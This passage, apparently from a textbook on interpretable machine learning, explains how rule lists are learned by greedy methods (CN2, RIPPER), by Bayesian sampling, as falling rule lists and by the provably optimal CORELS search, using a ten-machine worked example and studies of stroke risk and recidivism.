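| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 9 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |

This example limits each rule to one test and scores it with the Laplace estimate to keep the arithmetic short. It skips the significance test because none of these conditions would pass it on ten cases. Counts give the number of cases with a breakdown, then the number without.

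| Condition | Counts, first round | Score | Counts, second round | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 5 : 1 | 0.75 | none left | – |
| not old | 2 : 2 | 0.50 | 2 : 2 | 0.50 |
| serviced | 0 : 1 | 0.67 | none left | – |
| not serviced | 7 : 2 | 0.73 | 2 : 2 | 0.50 |
| hot | 4 : 1 | 0.71 | 2 : 0 | 0.75 |
| not hot | 3 : 2 | 0.57 | 0 : 2 | 0.75 |

"Old" has the highest score in the first round, (5 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.75, so the first rule is "if old, then breakdown". It captures machines 1 to 6, and the program recounts on the other four. "Not serviced" scored almost as high in the first round but no longer helps, because it fits all four remaining machines, two that broke down and two that didn't. "Hot" and "not hot" tie for the highest score, and both lead to the same predictions. Taking "hot" gives the list "if old, then breakdown, else if hot, then breakdown, else no breakdown".

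This list is wrong about machine 6, which is old but has just been serviced. Later rules cannot correct the error because the first rule already captures the machine. Starting with "serviced", which ranked fourth in the first round, gives a list without errors: "if serviced, then no breakdown, else if old, then breakdown, else if hot, then breakdown, else no breakdown". Exceptions are usually small groups, so a score that rewards large groups tends to put the broad rule above them. Allowing two tests per rule would also solve this case, since "old and not serviced" covers five breakdowns and no other machines, with a score of 0.86.

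When the best first rule is perfectly pure, Rivest's argument applies, and choosing it greedily doesn't reduce accuracy but can make the list longer. Suppose there are eight "yes" cases and two "no" cases. Feature B is true for four of the "yes" cases, C for the other four, and A for three of B's cases and three of C's. None of the three features is true for a "no" case. A scores highest (0.88 against 0.83), so it becomes the first rule. That leaves one "yes" case for B and one for C, so the greedy list needs three rules and makes one error if cut off at two. The list "if B then yes, else if C then yes, else no" classifies every case correctly with two rules.

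### RIPPER

Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, built RIPPER on IREP, an earlier program by Johannes Fürnkranz and Gerhard Widmer. With two classes, RIPPER learns rules only for the rarer, "positive" class and predicts the other by default, whereas CN2 can mix "yes" and "no" rules. The order of the rules in RIPPER's two-class lists therefore never affects the predictions, just as it doesn't in the recidivism list.

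*Growing.* RIPPER splits the remaining cases at random and uses two thirds of them to grow a rule. It starts with an empty condition and repeatedly adds the test with the highest information gain, until the rule fits no negative cases in this part of the data:

gain = p₁ × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

The rule covers p₀ positive and n₀ negative cases before the new test is added, and p₁ and n₁ after. The bracket measures how much purer the new test makes the rule, and multiplying by p₁ gives a higher score to tests that keep many positive cases.

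On the ten machines, the rarer class is "no breakdown", with three cases. If all ten are used to grow the rules, "serviced" has a gain of 1 × (log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.3) = 1.74, "not old" has 1.47 and "not hot" 0.83. "Serviced" is therefore chosen, and it needs no further conditions because it covers no breakdowns. Among the other nine machines, "not old" has the highest gain, 2.34, and adding "not hot" removes the last breakdowns. The result is "if serviced, then no breakdown, else if not old and not hot, then no breakdown, else breakdown", which makes no errors with two rules. But the first rule rests on a single serviced machine, and a rule with so little support could easily be an accident. The version of RIPPER in Weka, a free collection of machine learning programs, requires a rule to cover at least two cases by default.

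*Pruning.* RIPPER then tests the rule on the third of the cases that it held out. It considers deleting any run of tests from the end of the condition, and keeps the version with the highest value of

v = (p − n) / (p + n)

where p and n are the positive and negative held-out cases that the rule fits. IREP used (p + N − n)/(P + N) instead, with P and N the totals in the held-out data. By that measure, a rule that fits 2,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases beats one that fits 1,000 positive cases and a single negative one. Cohen's measure gives them 0.33 and 0.998. With its old measure, IREP had an error rate of 9.5% on the pattern "(a and b) or (a and c) or (a and d and e)", whether it saw 100 or 100,000 cases without any wrong labels. RIPPER's changes to pruning and stopping removed this barrier.

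IREP stopped adding rules as soon as a new rule was wrong on more than half of the held-out cases it matched, which often ended the list too early. Suppose each new rule is right 70% of the time but matches only three held-out cases. Each rule then has about a 22% chance of being wrong on at least two of them, and the chance of this happening at least once in ten such rules is about 91%.

RIPPER uses *minimum description length* (MDL), the principle of preferring the model that gives the shortest total encoding of the model plus the data. After each new rule, it computes the number of bits needed to write down the rules and to correct their errors. It stops when the total is more than 64 bits above the lowest total so far, or when no positive cases remain. The cost of picking out k items from n is

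S = k log₂(n/k) + (n − k) log₂(n/(n − k))

Identifying which two of 100 possible tests a condition uses takes about 14 bits. RIPPER adds a few bits for the number of tests, k, and halves the sum because features often overlap, which leaves about 8 bits. The same formula roughly estimates the bits needed to identify errors. Identifying ten wrong predictions among 1,000 cases takes 81 bits, nine take 74 and five take 45. A rule that corrects five of the ten errors therefore saves about 35 bits, well over the 8 needed to describe it, while a rule that corrects one saves less than 7 and isn't worth adding.

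The allowance of 64 bits lets RIPPER keep adding rules after a few that don't shorten the total description length, in case a better one follows. It then goes through the rules from last to first and deletes those whose removal shortens the total. In the example with features A, B and C, this step would remove A, since B and C together cover every case that A does.

*Revision.* The last stage revisits the finished rules in the order in which RIPPER learned them. For each rule, it builds two alternatives. The *replacement* starts from an empty condition, and the *revision* starts from the existing rule and adds tests to it. RIPPER prunes both to minimise the error of the whole list on held-out cases, whereas the original pruning used only the error of the rule being pruned. It then keeps whichever of the three versions gives the shortest total description, and learns new rules for any positive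 cases that the list now misses. This stage can be repeated, and Weka runs it twice by default.

One round of revision lowered the error rate on 28 of Cohen's 37 test problems and raised it on seven. Revision corrects some early greedy choices, but it changes one rule at a time while the others stay fixed, so it may not find the best list.

This approach is much faster than a more thorough search. On an artificial problem with 500,000 cases, a fifth of them mislabelled, Cohen ran RIPPER with two rounds of revision in 61 minutes on a computer of the time. He estimated that C4.5rules, then the leading rule learner, would have needed 79 years. C4.5rules extracts its starting rules from an unpruned decision tree, and with noisy data the number of those rules grows in proportion to the number of cases. RIPPER starts from a list of about the right size and only has to improve it.

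### Numeric features and several classes

Both programs accept numeric features. With CN2, the user divides each one into ranges, and the program tests whether a value lies above or below a boundary. RIPPER takes its thresholds from values in the training data and tests whether a feature is at most or at least the threshold. *Decision Rules* shows a list that RIPPER learned for predicting the sex of penguins. Its first rule predicts female if the body mass is at most 3,700 grams and the bill depth is at most 18.5 millimetres.

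CN2 and RIPPER also accept more than two classes. Entropy, the significance test and the Laplace estimate work for any number of classes, and Clark and Niblett applied CN2 to a problem with 22 classes, the possible sites of a primary tumour. RIPPER learns rules for one class at a time, starting with the rarest.

Learning a rule list, like reading one, works with numeric inputs and more than two classes. Even Rivest's algorithm needs only a pool of conditions that is not too large and that a program can check quickly. Comparisons of a number with a threshold qualify. The algorithm looks for a condition where all the remaining cases that fit it have the same outcome, and this test works for any number of outcomes.

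## Choosing a whole list by Bayesian probability

A greedy program fixes its first rule before choosing the others, which led to the mistake about machine 6 in the ten-machine example. Bayesian methods instead score each complete list by its probability given the training data, and they can still replace the first rule after adding the fifth.

### Pre-mined rules

Comparing whole lists is only practical if the number of conditions is limited. The stroke study described below has 4,148 yes-no features, which make more than eight million pairs. Programs therefore first collect *pre-mined rules*, which are all the conditions that have at most two or so tests and fit enough of the training cases. Despite the name, these are only conditions, and the outcomes are added later. Collecting them is fast because if "A" fits too few cases, so does "A and B", and the program can skip every longer condition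 that contains A. Letham and colleagues used a standard program called FP-Growth. They note that the choice is unimportant, since any such program returns all the conditions that meet the limits on length and number of cases.

Wang and Rudin (2014), in *Falling Rule Lists*, give counts for a small data set of 961 breast tumours with 13 yes-no features. There are 91 possible conditions of one or two tests (13 single features and 78 pairs), and 43 of them each match at least 5% of the cases. These 43 can form about 4.4 billion lists of six rules, which is too many for a program to score them all.

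### The prior and the likelihood

Bayesian Rule Lists, the method of Letham and colleagues, ranks lists by their *posterior* probability, which is proportional to the *prior* (how plausible the list is before one looks at the outcomes) times the *likelihood* (how probable the observed outcomes are under that list). The prior amounts to a recipe for drawing a list at random:

1. Draw the number of rules m, with probability proportional to Tᵐ/m!. The user chooses T, the expected length, which the papers write as λ.
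2. For each rule, draw the number of tests c, with probability proportional to ηᶜ/c!. The user also chooses η, the expected number of tests.
3. Pick one of the unused conditions with that many tests, all equally likely.

With T = 3, the prior probability that a list has two rules is 22%, the probability that it has three is also 22%, and the probability that it has six or more is 8%. With η = 1 and a limit of two tests per rule, a rule has one test with probability 2/3 and two tests with probability 1/3.

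Each rule, and the default, has its own outcome probabilities, which the method estimates from the cases the rule captures:

probability of outcome l = (N_l + α_l) / (N + sum of all α)

N is the number of cases captured, N_l is the number of those with outcome l, and the α's are *pseudocounts*, imaginary cases added in advance. Letham and colleagues set every α to 1, which gives the Laplace estimate that CN2 uses. So the 0.75 that "old" scored as a first rule for the ten machines is also that rule's probability of a breakdown. If "serviced" comes first, it captures only one machine, which kept running, and the probability of a breakdown is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 33%. The pseudocounts keep this probability above zero because one machine is little evidence.

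The likelihood averages over all possible outcome probabilities of a rule. With two outcomes and pseudocounts of 1, a rule that captures N₁ cases of one kind and N₀ of the other contributes the factor

N₁! × N₀! / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)!

and the likelihood of the list is the product of these factors, including the one for the default. Counts of 5 and 1 give 1/42, and counts of 5 and 0 give 1/6, so purer groups score higher.

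The next table applies this to three lists for the machines, with T = 3 and a pool of the six single tests. For example, the prior of "old, then hot" is 3²/2! for its length times 1/6 × 1/5 for the choice of conditions, omitting a constant that all lists share and that cancels. The last column doubles every count, as if there were twenty machines in the same proportions.

| List | Prior | Likelihood, 10 machines | Posterior relative to the empty list, 10 machines | The same, 20 machines |
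|---|---|---|---|---|
| default only | 1 | 1/1,320 | 1 | 1 |
| old, hot, default | 0.15 | 1/378 | 0.52 | 5.7 |
| serviced, old, hot, default | 0.0375 | 1/108 | 0.46 | 37 |

The third list makes no errors, but ten machines are too few to justify its three rules, so the empty list is the most probable. With twenty machines, the error-free list is far more probable than the other two.

### Searching by small random changes

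Letham and colleagues explore the possible lists with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is too large to compute in full. The program starts from a list drawn at random from the prior. At each step it randomly proposes to move a rule to another position, add a condition from the pool, or remove a rule. It accepts the change if the new list is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new list's posterior to the current list's. A correction allows for the fact that some changes are easier to propose than to reverse. A chain that has reached "old, hot" can therefore repair the greedy mistake in one step, by inserting "serviced" at the top.

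After many steps, the chain visits each list roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Letham and colleagues ran three chains from different starting points, discarded the first half of each and checked that the chains agreed.

The most probable list tends to be too short, because there are many more long lists than short ones and each long list gets a smaller share of the prior. In the ten-machine example, the empty list is the most probable, but the six one-rule lists are together 3.6 times as probable. Letham and colleagues therefore compute the average length and the average number of tests per rule over all the sampled lists, and report the most probable list that is close to both averages. Another option is to average the predictions of all the sampled lists. This is usually more accurate, but then no single list explains a prediction.

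### The stroke study

Letham and colleagues tested the method on insurance claims from Medicaid, the American public health programme for low-income people. They took all 12,586 patients with a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and a year of records before and after it. Within a year of the diagnosis, 1,786 of them (14%) had a stroke. The features were 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, plus age and sex. With a support threshold of 10% and at most two tests per rule condition, the pool held between 2,162 and 2,240 rule conditions, depending on which fifth of the patients they held out for testing. They set T = 3 and η = 1 to get lists about as complex as the CHADS₂ score.

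One of the five resulting lists reads:

| Condition | Estimated risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| else cerebrovascular disorder (an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| else transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| else narrowed or blocked carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% |
| else altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
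| else aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| else | 8.7% |

The 95% interval for the first rule runs from 53.8% to 63.8%, which implies that the rule captured only about 370 patients, or about 4% of the training data. A threshold of 10% of all patients would have excluded this rule, the strongest in the list, so the 10% threshold evidently applies within each outcome group. A condition can therefore enter the pool by fitting a tenth of the stroke patients.

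The comparison used the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen stroke patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without a stroke. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | AUC | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Rule Lists, average of all sampled lists | 0.775 | 21 minutes |
| Random forest (500 trees that vote) | 0.774 | 699 minutes |
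| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 3 seconds |
| Bayesian Rule Lists, single list | 0.756 | 21 minutes |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 303 minutes |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | – |
| CART (decision tree) | 0.704 | 13 minutes |
| C5.0 (decision tree) | 0.704 | 3 minutes |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 0.677 | – |

CHA₂DS₂-VASc is a later version of CHADS₂ with three more risk factors, and it did worse than CHADS₂ here. Letham and colleagues suspect that adding up points is a poor model of stroke risk. In the study that calibrated the newer score, patients with 8 points had a lower estimated risk (6.7%) than patients with 7 points (9.6%).

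The single list beat both medical scores, but it had the advantage of learning from the same database that supplied the test patients, whereas the scores came from other populations. Its lead over CHADS₂ was larger among the 8,368 women (0.747 against 0.717) than among the 4,218 men (0.738 against 0.730), and results varied by about 0.03 from one test group to the next.

Letham and colleagues write the likelihood for any number of outcomes, L, so each rule has L probabilities that sum to one. But every experiment in the paper has only two outcomes: stroke or no stroke, survival or death on the *Titanic*, a win or no win for X at noughts and crosses, and one of two labels in simulated data.

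### Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists

*Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2016) keeps this model but redesigns the search. Almost all the computing time goes into finding which rule captures which case, and the paper speeds up this step in several ways.

The program stores each condition as a bit vector, a string with a one for each case that meets the condition and a zero for each case that doesn't. For the ten machines, "old" is 1111110000 and "hot" is 0001111100. The machines that "hot" captures after "old" are those with a one in the second string and a zero in the first, 0000001100. Processors can make this comparison on many digits at once, and a string for a million cases takes 125 kilobytes.

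A change at position k doesn't affect the rules above it, so the program reuses their results and recomputes only from position k down. This cut the running time by about half.

The first rules of a list, its prefix, limit how probable the whole list can be. The best conceivable ending would have one rule that captures all the remaining positive cases and another that captures all the remaining negative ones. If a list with this ending is less probable than the best list found so far, no list with that prefix can be the most probable one. In noughts and crosses, a list that starts with two uninformative conditions about single squares has a log posterior of at most −272.5, and the program had already found a list with −105.0. The program uses the bound to reject bad first rules whenever it starts a new chain, which made it ten times faster in some cases.

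The faster computation and a move from Python to C together made the program more than a hundred times as fast as the original on the same data, conditions and number of steps. The timings below are for the new program running 20 chains of 5,000 steps on a laptop, with a pool of about 300 conditions.

| Data set | Cases | Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists | CART | RIPPER (Weka) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
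| Titanic | 2,201 | 0.4 s | 0.02 s | 6 s |
| Telephone customers | 7,043 | 5 s | 0.2 s | 37 s |
| Adult (income) | 45,121 | 18 s | 0.8 s | 1,006 s |

The program took 45 minutes on a million census records with about 1,000 conditions, while CART took 33 minutes. On 50,000 records with 50,000 conditions, the program took two and a half hours and CART took 84 seconds, so a large pool of conditions slows the program more than a large number of records does. *RuleMatrix* (2018), which uses the program to explain other classifiers, reports a similar time of about 30 minutes for 200,000 cases with 14 features.

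Yang and colleagues treat only two outcomes, and R Documentation's *fit the scalable bayesian rule lists model* likewise specifies one positive and one negative label. The mathematics also allows more than two outcomes, in which case the ideal ending in the prefix bound would have one rule for each.

A fast search may not find the best list. Angelino and colleagues, whose CORELS program proves that its lists are optimal, object that nobody can tell how far a Bayesian list is from the optimum. Yang and colleagues reply that their program probably finds the optimum too, since CORELS shows that such problems can be solved. This is weak evidence, because the two programs optimise different scores.

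### How much the user's settings matter

Proença and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, object that Bayesian methods rely heavily on settings that the analyst has to tune. Tuning takes computing time and uses data that could otherwise go to training. Another concern is circularity, since a user who asks for three rules and gets a short list has not learned that the problem is simple.

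Letham and colleagues reply that a user can set T and η from prior belief, since T is the list length the user expects to need and η is the expected number of tests per rule. The way they choose which list to report also counters the pull towards very short lists. In their experiment on noughts and crosses, they set T = 8 and η = 3, and their method found the eight ways to get three in a row and made no errors. This is only weak support for their reply, since they knew the answer when they chose the settings.

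The stroke lists are better evidence that the data can outweigh the user's choice of T. With T = 3, the printed list has six rules, a length that the prior made unlikely. Yang and colleagues started from T = 5 on every data set, then set T to the length of the resulting list and ran the program again. Their printed list for the income data has 18 rules. They also prove an upper limit on the length of the most probable list by comparing long lists with the empty one, as in the table for the machines. With T = 3, ten features and 100 cases of each outcome, the limit is about 36 rules, so the most probable list can still be much longer than T.

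T has so little effect because adding a rule to a list of m rules multiplies the length part of the prior by T/(m + 1), so doubling T only doubles the relative probability of each extra rule. Each extra rule also needs a particular condition from the pool, and if the pool holds 2,000 pairs, this divides the prior by about 6,000. The prior therefore favours short lists mainly because of the size of the pool, which depends on the support threshold and the limit on tests. These settings deserve at least as much scrutiny as T, because a condition left out of the pool can't appear in the list, however much data there is.

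### Falling rule lists

In the stroke list above, the risk rises from 15.8% to 16.0% between the fourth and fifth rules, and from 4.6% to 8.7% at the end. A doctor therefore cannot rely on the order of the rules to find the patients at highest risk. Wang and Rudin introduced falling rule lists, in which the risk never rises down the list.

They build this requirement into the prior. Each rule's odds of the outcome are the odds of the rule below it, or of the default for the last rule, multiplied by a factor of at least 1. In their list for breast tumours, the default has a risk of 10.4% (odds of 0.116). The rule above it, for round tumours in patients of 60 or over, has a risk of 26.1% (odds of 0.353), so the factor is 3.0. The top rule, for irregularly shaped tumours in patients of 60 or over, has a risk of 85%.

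Wang and Rudin also worked with a hospital to predict which of 7,944 patients would return within 30 days. Their list has eight rules, with conditions chosen from a pool of 103. It starts with patients who have bed sores and have missed appointments (33% returned), then patients with a poor prognosis who need maximum care (28%), then patients in poor condition who have missed appointments (25%). The default group of 3,031 patients had a risk of 0.9%. The first three rules cover 17% of the patients and a little over half of the returns, so staff who have time to follow up only that many people need only those three rules.

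The requirement somewhat reduces accuracy on some data sets. On the hospital data, falling lists had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression and 0.79 for a random forest. On four public data sets, they scored between 0.82 and 0.95, 0.03 to 0.06 below the best method on each.

A falling list also cannot put a low-risk exception above a general high-risk rule, whichever algorithm learns the list. The error-free list for the ten machines starts with "if serviced, then no breakdown". This rule has the lowest risk, so the list is not a falling list. With one test per rule, no falling list gets all ten machines right. With two tests per rule, the exception can move into the conditions, as in "if old and not serviced, then breakdown, else if hot and not serviced, then breakdown, else no breakdown".

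Some datasets have no useful falling list. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (Chen and Rudin, 2017) gives an example with 14 positive and 5 negative cases, in which every condition fits 8 positive and 3 negative ones. Any first rule then has a risk of 8/11, or 73%, and the remaining cases have a risk of 6/8, or 75%. Because the risk rises, only the empty list qualifies, although a gap this small could easily be chance. The paper's "softly falling" lists allow such rises, but the search penalizes each one in proportion to its size. The finished list then gives each rule the lowest risk found for it or any earlier rule, which here is 73% for both groups.

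Chen and Rudin replaced the Bayesian search with a method that directly minimises errors plus a penalty for each rule, and let the user weight missed cases more heavily than false alarms. Their program builds lists at random but skips any prefix that cannot lead to a falling list or cannot beat the best list found so far. On data from 45,211 customers of a bank, it usually had to consider fewer than 60 of the 276 conditions at each step. It tended to reach a lower weighted error sooner than the Bayesian program, which is not surprising, since the Bayesian program isn't designed to minimise that error.

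Neither program guarantees the best falling list. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) criticize both for this, for needing a pre-mined pool, and for producing only one list per run, which slows down work with experts who want changes. They also call falling lists a highly restricted class of models. Their alternative is a decision tree that may branch, with a penalty for each branching, as long as the risk falls along every path from the top. For the ten machines, such a tree can first check whether a machine is old, then check "serviced" for the old ones and "hot" for the others. It makes no errors with one test at each step, while a falling list limited to one test per step must make some. On many public data sets, falling trees matched or outperformed falling lists, and they often needed fewer checks to classify the high-risk cases.

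## Finding the provably best list

The learning programs described so far can return a very good list, but none of them can show that no better list exists. Angelino and colleagues built CORELS (short for Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS) to do both. Like the Bayesian programs, it starts from a pool of pre-mined conditions. It then looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = (share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × K

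Here K is the number of rules, excluding the default, and λ is the length penalty. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule adds as much to R as misclassifying 1% of the training cases, so it has to prevent at least that many errors to be worth adding. The rule list in the invented table of 1,000 people had three rules and made 335 errors. With λ = 0.005, each rule adds as much as five errors, so R is 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350, equivalent to 350 errors.

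The search only has to choose which conditions to use and in what order, because the best outcome for each rule is then the majority outcome among the cases it captures. The pool for the Florida recidivism data holds about 122 conditions. That gives one empty list, 122 lists of one rule, 14,762 of two and 1,771,440 of three, for a total of 1,786,325 lists of up to three rules. There are more than 210 million lists of four rules and almost 25 billion of five.

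Angelino and colleagues estimate that scoring every list of up to five rules, at 1.3 microseconds each, would take nine hours. That would not rule out a better list with more rules, and scoring every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years.

### Branch and bound

CORELS avoids most of this work with *branch and bound*, a standard technique that rules out whole families of candidates at once. It works as follows:

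1. Record the best list found so far and its R. At the start this can be the empty list.
2. Take a prefix from a queue of prefixes that still need checking, and compute its lower bound b, which is the share of all training cases that the prefix captures and gets wrong, plus λ for each of its rules.
3. If b is at least as high as the best R so far, discard the prefix.
4. Otherwise add a default rule, compute R for the resulting list, and record it if it is the best so far. Then put every prefix that is one rule longer into the queue.
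5. Stop when the queue is empty.

The bound leaves out the default rule's errors because later rules might correct them, but it includes the prefix's errors because the prefix has already captured those cases. Every extension therefore makes all the prefix's errors and is penalized for at least as many rules, so its R cannot be lower than b.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people are men, and 370 of those men faced a new charge. If a list starts with "if male, then no", its first rule makes 370 errors and adds a penalty equal to 5 more, so b is 0.375. This is higher than the best R found so far, 0.350, so CORELS discards the prefix, and with it the 205,632,362 lists of up to five rules that begin this way.

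The pruning test can be slightly stricter. Extending a list adds at least one rule, which adds at least λ to the penalty, so if b + λ is at least the best R found so far, no extension can improve on that R. Angelino and colleagues call this the lookahead bound.

The ten machines from the greedy example are a small enough data set that we can follow the whole search. The pool again contains six single tests, and λ is 0.05, so the penalty for each rule is half the penalty for misclassifying one machine.

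| Prefix | Errors in the prefix | b | Errors of the default | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.30 |
| serviced | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.25 |
| old | 1 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.35 |
| hot | 1 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.35 |
| not serviced | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| not old | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 |
| not hot | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 |
| old, hot | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| serviced, old | 0 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| serviced, hot | 0 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
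| serviced, old, hot | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

After the six one-rule prefixes, the best R is 0.25, and the three that start with "not" drop out because their b is also 0.25. Extending the other three gives 15 two-rule prefixes, including the greedy list, "old, hot", with an R of 0.20. Only "serviced, old" and "serviced, hot" can still lead to a better list. Adding "hot" to the first gives the error-free list, with an R of 0.15. Adding any rule to the second would give an R of at least 0.15, so the program discards it, which leaves the queue empty. The search has scored 26 of the 1,957 prefixes that six conditions can form. It has found the list that the greedy program missed and proved that no list from the pool has a lower R.

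### The other bounds

The best list can have at most 1/(2λ) rules. An empty list predicts the more common outcome, so it is wrong about at most half of the cases, while a list with more rules than that would have penalties above 0.5. This limit is 50 rules for λ = 0.01 and 100 for λ = 0.005, which is too loose to help much by itself, but it tightens as the search finds better lists. With λ = 0.005, once the best R is 0.350, no better list can have 70 rules or more, and a prefix with b = 0.340 can take at most one more rule, since two would bring it to 0.350.

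*Support.* Each rule in the best list must capture, and correctly classify, at least a share λ of the training cases. Deleting a rule sends its cases down the list, where in the worst case every one it had classified correctly is now wrong. If those cases made up less than λ of the training set, the saved penalty would outweigh the new errors, and the shorter list would be better. For the recidivism data, with 6,217 training cases and λ = 0.005, each rule must classify at least 32 people correctly.

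This bound also justifies the pre-mining. In the Bayesian programs, the chosen support threshold can exclude a useful condition. CORELS can drop every condition that fits less than λ of the cases without risk of losing the best list, because a condition captures at most the cases it fits. By a similar argument, it can also drop conditions that fit more than 1 − λ of the cases. On the recidivism data, these two filters cut the pool from about 130 conditions to between 121 and 123. The bound doesn't justify the limit of two tests per condition, so a better list with a three-test rule may exist.

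*Order.* The prefixes "serviced, old" and "old, serviced" both capture machines 1 to 6 and leave the same four machines. The first makes no errors and the second makes one, because "old" captures machine 6 before "serviced" can. Any ending would add the same errors to both prefixes, so only the first needs extending. CORELS keeps a table of the best order found for each set of conditions and drops the others. With 100 conditions and up to five rules, this *permutation bound* alone reduces the number of prefixes from 9.1 billion to 390 million. The same reasoning applies to prefixes with different conditions that capture the same cases, but Angelino and colleagues found no efficient way to look those up.

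*Identical cases.* If 40 people are alike in every feature and 15 of them faced a new charge, any list gets at least 15 of them wrong. CORELS adds these unavoidable errors to b for the cases a prefix has not yet captured. For example, the prefix "if female, then no" makes 65 errors among the 200 women, so with the penalty its b is 70 people, far below 350. But if the unavoidable errors among the 800 men come to 280, b rises to 350. No extension can then do better than 350, and CORELS can discard the prefix.

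The unavoidable errors come from the data, not the if-then form, so they limit any classifier that uses only these features, including a black-box model.

### How long the search takes

Angelino and colleagues timed CORELS on a server, using one processor thread, and repeated each run on ten different training sets. The New York data are police stops from 2014. The New York training sets are larger than the number of original records because they duplicated records of the rare stops that turned up a weapon.

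| Data | Records | Training cases | Conditions | λ | Time to find the best list | Time to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida recidivism | 6,907 | 6,217 | 122 | 0.005 | 1 s | 1 min |
| New York stops | 29,595 | 50,743 | 46 | 0.04 | 0.002 s | 0.6 s |
| New York stops | 29,595 | 50,743 | 46 | 0.01 | 0.008 s | 70 s |
| New York stops | 29,595 | 50,743 | 46 | 0.0025 | 56 s | 27 min |

The CORELS paper reports that the program usually finds the best list in seconds and proves that it is the best within about ten minutes. The run in the last row took longer because a small λ weakens every bound that depends on it. The program had to look at prefixes of up to 17 rules, although the best lists had between six and ten.

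The search spends most of its time proving that its best list is optimal. A run is still useful if the user stops it early, because the lowest b left in the queue limits how much better an undiscovered list could be. If the best list found so far has an R of 0.350 and no remaining prefix has a b below 0.330, that list's R is at most 0.020 above the optimum.

To see which parts matter, Angelino and colleagues removed them one at a time.

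| Removed | Slowdown, recidivism (λ = 0.005) | Slowdown, New York stops (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the prefixes with the lowest b first | 1.1× | 2.0× |
| Support bounds | 1.5× | 1.1× |
| Lookahead bound | 13× | 1.6× |
| Permutation bound | 8× | more than 68× |
| Identical-cases bound | more than 180× | 3.8× |

The figures marked "more than" come from runs that Angelino and colleagues had to stop. Without the identical-cases bound, the recidivism runs used about 250 gigabytes of memory in a little over two hours and were still far from a proof of optimality.

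The search relies on different bounds for the two data sets, probably because of differences in the data and in prefix length. The recidivism data have only 13 yes-no features for 6,217 people, so many people have the same features but different outcomes. In the New York runs, the program reached prefixes of 11 rules, whose conditions can be ordered in almost 40 million ways, compared with 120 for the five-rule prefixes in the recidivism runs.

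With all the bounds in place, CORELS checked about 28 million prefixes on the recidivism data. Angelino and colleagues estimate that this computation would have taken 13.5 days on a computer from 1984, the year the tree-learning program CART appeared. This may help explain why nobody had built such a program earlier.

The number of records matters much less than the number of useful conditions. CORELS also found optimal lists for 325,800 police stops with 28 conditions. Angelino and colleagues expect it to run into trouble when there are many relevant, strongly correlated features, because many prefixes then score almost equally well and the program can discard few of them.

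### What the proof covers

The proof shows that no list built from the given pool has a lower R on the training data for the chosen λ. Changing the pool, the training data or λ can change which list is best. For the ten machines, the error-free list is best for any λ below 0.1, and the empty list is best for any λ above 0.1. On the recidivism data, all ten runs with λ = 0.02 gave a single rule, "if more than 3 prior offences, then yes". With λ = 0.01 the best lists had two or three rules, and with λ = 0.005 they had three or four.

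Other lists may tie with the provably best list or come very close. The proof doesn't guarantee accuracy on new cases. On the recidivism data, average accuracy on the training cases was never more than about one percentage point above accuracy on the test cases. Short lists have little room to overfit, but a tiny λ or a large pool would leave more room.

The proof is mainly useful for finding out why a model does badly. Rudin and Ertekin, in *Learning Customized and Optimized Lists of Rules with Mathematical Programming*, point out that when a greedy program returns a poor model, nobody can tell whether simple rules cannot fit the data or the program chose the wrong ones. An exact search shows which is true for the pool it used. If the best possible list is still much less accurate than a black-box model, a better search will not help, and the remaining options are other conditions, a smaller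 λ or another kind of model.

### Integer programming

Before CORELS, Rudin and Ertekin had written the same task as an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities over whole-number variables that a general-purpose solver can optimise. Their program gives each pre-mined rule a height in the list. For every pair of a case and a rule, a yes-no variable records whether that rule decides that case, and the constraints force the deciding rule to be the highest one that fits. The pool also includes "else yes" and "else no", and the list ends at whichever of these is higher up. The solver maximises

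correct predictions − C × (number of rules) − C₁ × (number of tests)

which, unlike the CORELS objective, also makes a long condition cost more than a short one.

One example rule list predicts whether an emergency room will be full. Its third rule predicts "not full" if there is football on television, and it is right on all seven days it captures. The fourth rule predicts "full" if there is snow or ice, and the default is "not full". Without the football rule, most of those seven days would reach the default and still be predicted "not full", but any with snow or ice would be predicted "full". If there were two such days, the football rule would prevent two errors, and with C = 3 the solver would drop it.

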